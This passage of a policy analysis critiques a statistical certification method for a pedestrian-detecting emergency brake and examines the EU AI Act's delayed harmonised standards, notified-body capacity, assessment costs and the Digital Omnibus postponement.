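Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a camera system that detects pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brake. They borrow their δ from aviation, one failure per billion hours, and divide it among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each disturbance counts according to how often it occurs:

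Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is the share of driving time with disturbance *i*. If glare occurs 1% of the time and the authority gives it half of the total allowance, the brake is allowed to fail at most once in 20 million hours of glare.

The measurement starts with one image that the network classifies correctly. The software makes many slightly disturbed copies of it. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to do so, the software calculates how likely a disturbance is to cause an error. It then averages the results for many images and adds a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality.

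The example contains no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and accept that a full validation would need a real system, but they also write in their conclusion that the procedure produces an auditable certificate for the brake. It hasn't yet done so, and the arithmetic suggests that it can't at this level of risk. With *n* images and a margin *t*, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence if:

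*n* ≥ ln(100)/(2*t*²)

The margin alone can't exceed one in a billion, or even a system with no observed errors would fail. That requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a million images per second would need roughly 73,000 years, not counting any disturbed copies. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative, but they don't work out this number. The ordinary rule for failure-free tests would require about 4.6 billion cases at the same confidence, which is still far too many for most developers.

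The method also tests only images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses one pedestrian in 20 on a clear day could therefore get an excellent score, as long as glare and scratches don't change its correct answers.

Another problem is extrapolating from a limited number of samples to events with a probability of one in a billion. In a normal distribution, these events lie about six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of a few thousand contains no data to check the extrapolation against. Earlier work compared the method with exact calculations for small collision-avoidance networks and found differences of less than 1%. That is a good result for ordinary purposes, but an error of even 0.01 percentage points would be 100,000 times the permitted failure rate.

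If the values don't follow a normal distribution, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they do. The certificate would then cover only the disturbances that produce normally distributed values, and may exclude those that lead to pedestrian deaths. They do want the certificate to identify the disturbances it excludes.

The proposal's best idea is that an authority could publish a maximum failure rate and let developers choose any valid test. This doesn't depend on the software. But Levy and Perl chose their own δ, so the example doesn't show whether a real authority would be willing to say how many deaths are acceptable.

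### One standard out of ten subjects

Harmonised standards were meant to keep each assessor from having to write its own catalogue. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

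Quality management probably came first because standards bodies have written rules for managing organisations for decades, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues describe many of the technical questions as still being researched. For example, the AI Act requires representative data, but they find no exact definition of this for large collections of images. A standard on accuracy can describe how to choose a metric and run a test, but it can hardly set one pass mark for AI systems used on tumours, lift doors and toy robots.

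If the other standards stay missing, more makers of biometric systems and toys will need an outside assessor, and the assessors have no agreed method either. One might use a list like the Swiss scheme's 139 objectives and another a list like TÜV AUSTRIA's roughly 200 requirements, so they could reach different verdicts on the same product.

### Finding and paying an assessor

The Digital Omnibus introduced codes for types of AI system, so that a national authority can designate a notified body only for the types that the body understands. For example, a body's experience with lifts doesn't qualify it to assess software that analyses X-rays.

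The 18-month interim period for bodies that already assess products under other EU laws began on 27 July 2026. It ends about six months before the AI requirements for medical devices and lifts take effect, so it mainly gives these bodies time to prepare their applications, and lets early applicants get started.

Medical devices are a discouraging precedent. Assessment bodies, known as notified bodies, could apply for designation under the EU's new device regulation from November 2017, but the first was not designated until January 2019. About 20 had been designated when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. According to the Commission's surveys of these bodies, they commonly took more than a year to issue a certificate. Legislators extended the deadlines in 2023 because they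 feared hospitals would run short of devices.

Some of that delay came from manufacturers, who often sent incomplete files. Certifying AI may also be easier in one respect, because the notified body for a medical device already has to examine the product. But the work will need people who understand both medicine and machine learning, and AI companies want to hire them too.

The Commission expected the checks to be cheap. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. At an assumed €200 an hour, €7,500 buys 37.5 hours of an assessor's time, or less than nine minutes for each of the Swiss scheme's 260 ways of showing compliance. No assessor would need to use all 260 for every system, but 37.5 hours would leave little time to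 draw a new random sample or have doctors label it.

A company without a quality management system would have to spend much more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000. Makers of medical devices and lifts usually have one already, so the cost would fall mostly on newcomers to regulated markets.

### Was the delay necessary?

The official reason for postponing the high-risk rules was that standards and national authorities weren't ready, and the evidence supports this. In September 2025, 11 months before the first of these rules were due, Schweighofer and colleagues wrote that no detailed conformity assessment scheme existed yet. If the rules had applied on time, some providers would have needed a certificate that almost no organisation could issue.

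Industry had also asked for the delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled one out, then proposed a postponement in November. Companies also had some influence over the missing standards, because their employees and consultants make up a large part of the committee that writes them, though this doesn't show that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

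A lack of standards can't explain everything in the omnibus. The law also postponed employers' duty to tell workers when introducing a high-risk system and public bodies' duty to consider how software might affect people's rights, though neither duty depends on a technical standard. Late standards also don't explain why machinery was removed from the AI Act's direct scope, or why makers can keep selling an unchanged model indefinitely after the deadline.

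The Commission originally proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were available, and no later than the two dates. Legislators instead fixed the start at those dates. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready early, and they will start without standards if the work is delayed again.

Some delay to outside assessment seems to have been necessary in practice, but the breadth of the postponement and the permanent exemptions look more like concessions to industry. Certifiers also have money at stake. TÜV AUSTRIA runs a joint venture that supplies AI audits, CertX helped design the scheme it could sell, and every product that the law exempts from outside assessment is lost business for companies like them. Others can easily check their statistical arguments, but their estimates of how many products need an outside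 assessor deserve as much suspicion as manufacturers' estimates of what one would cost.
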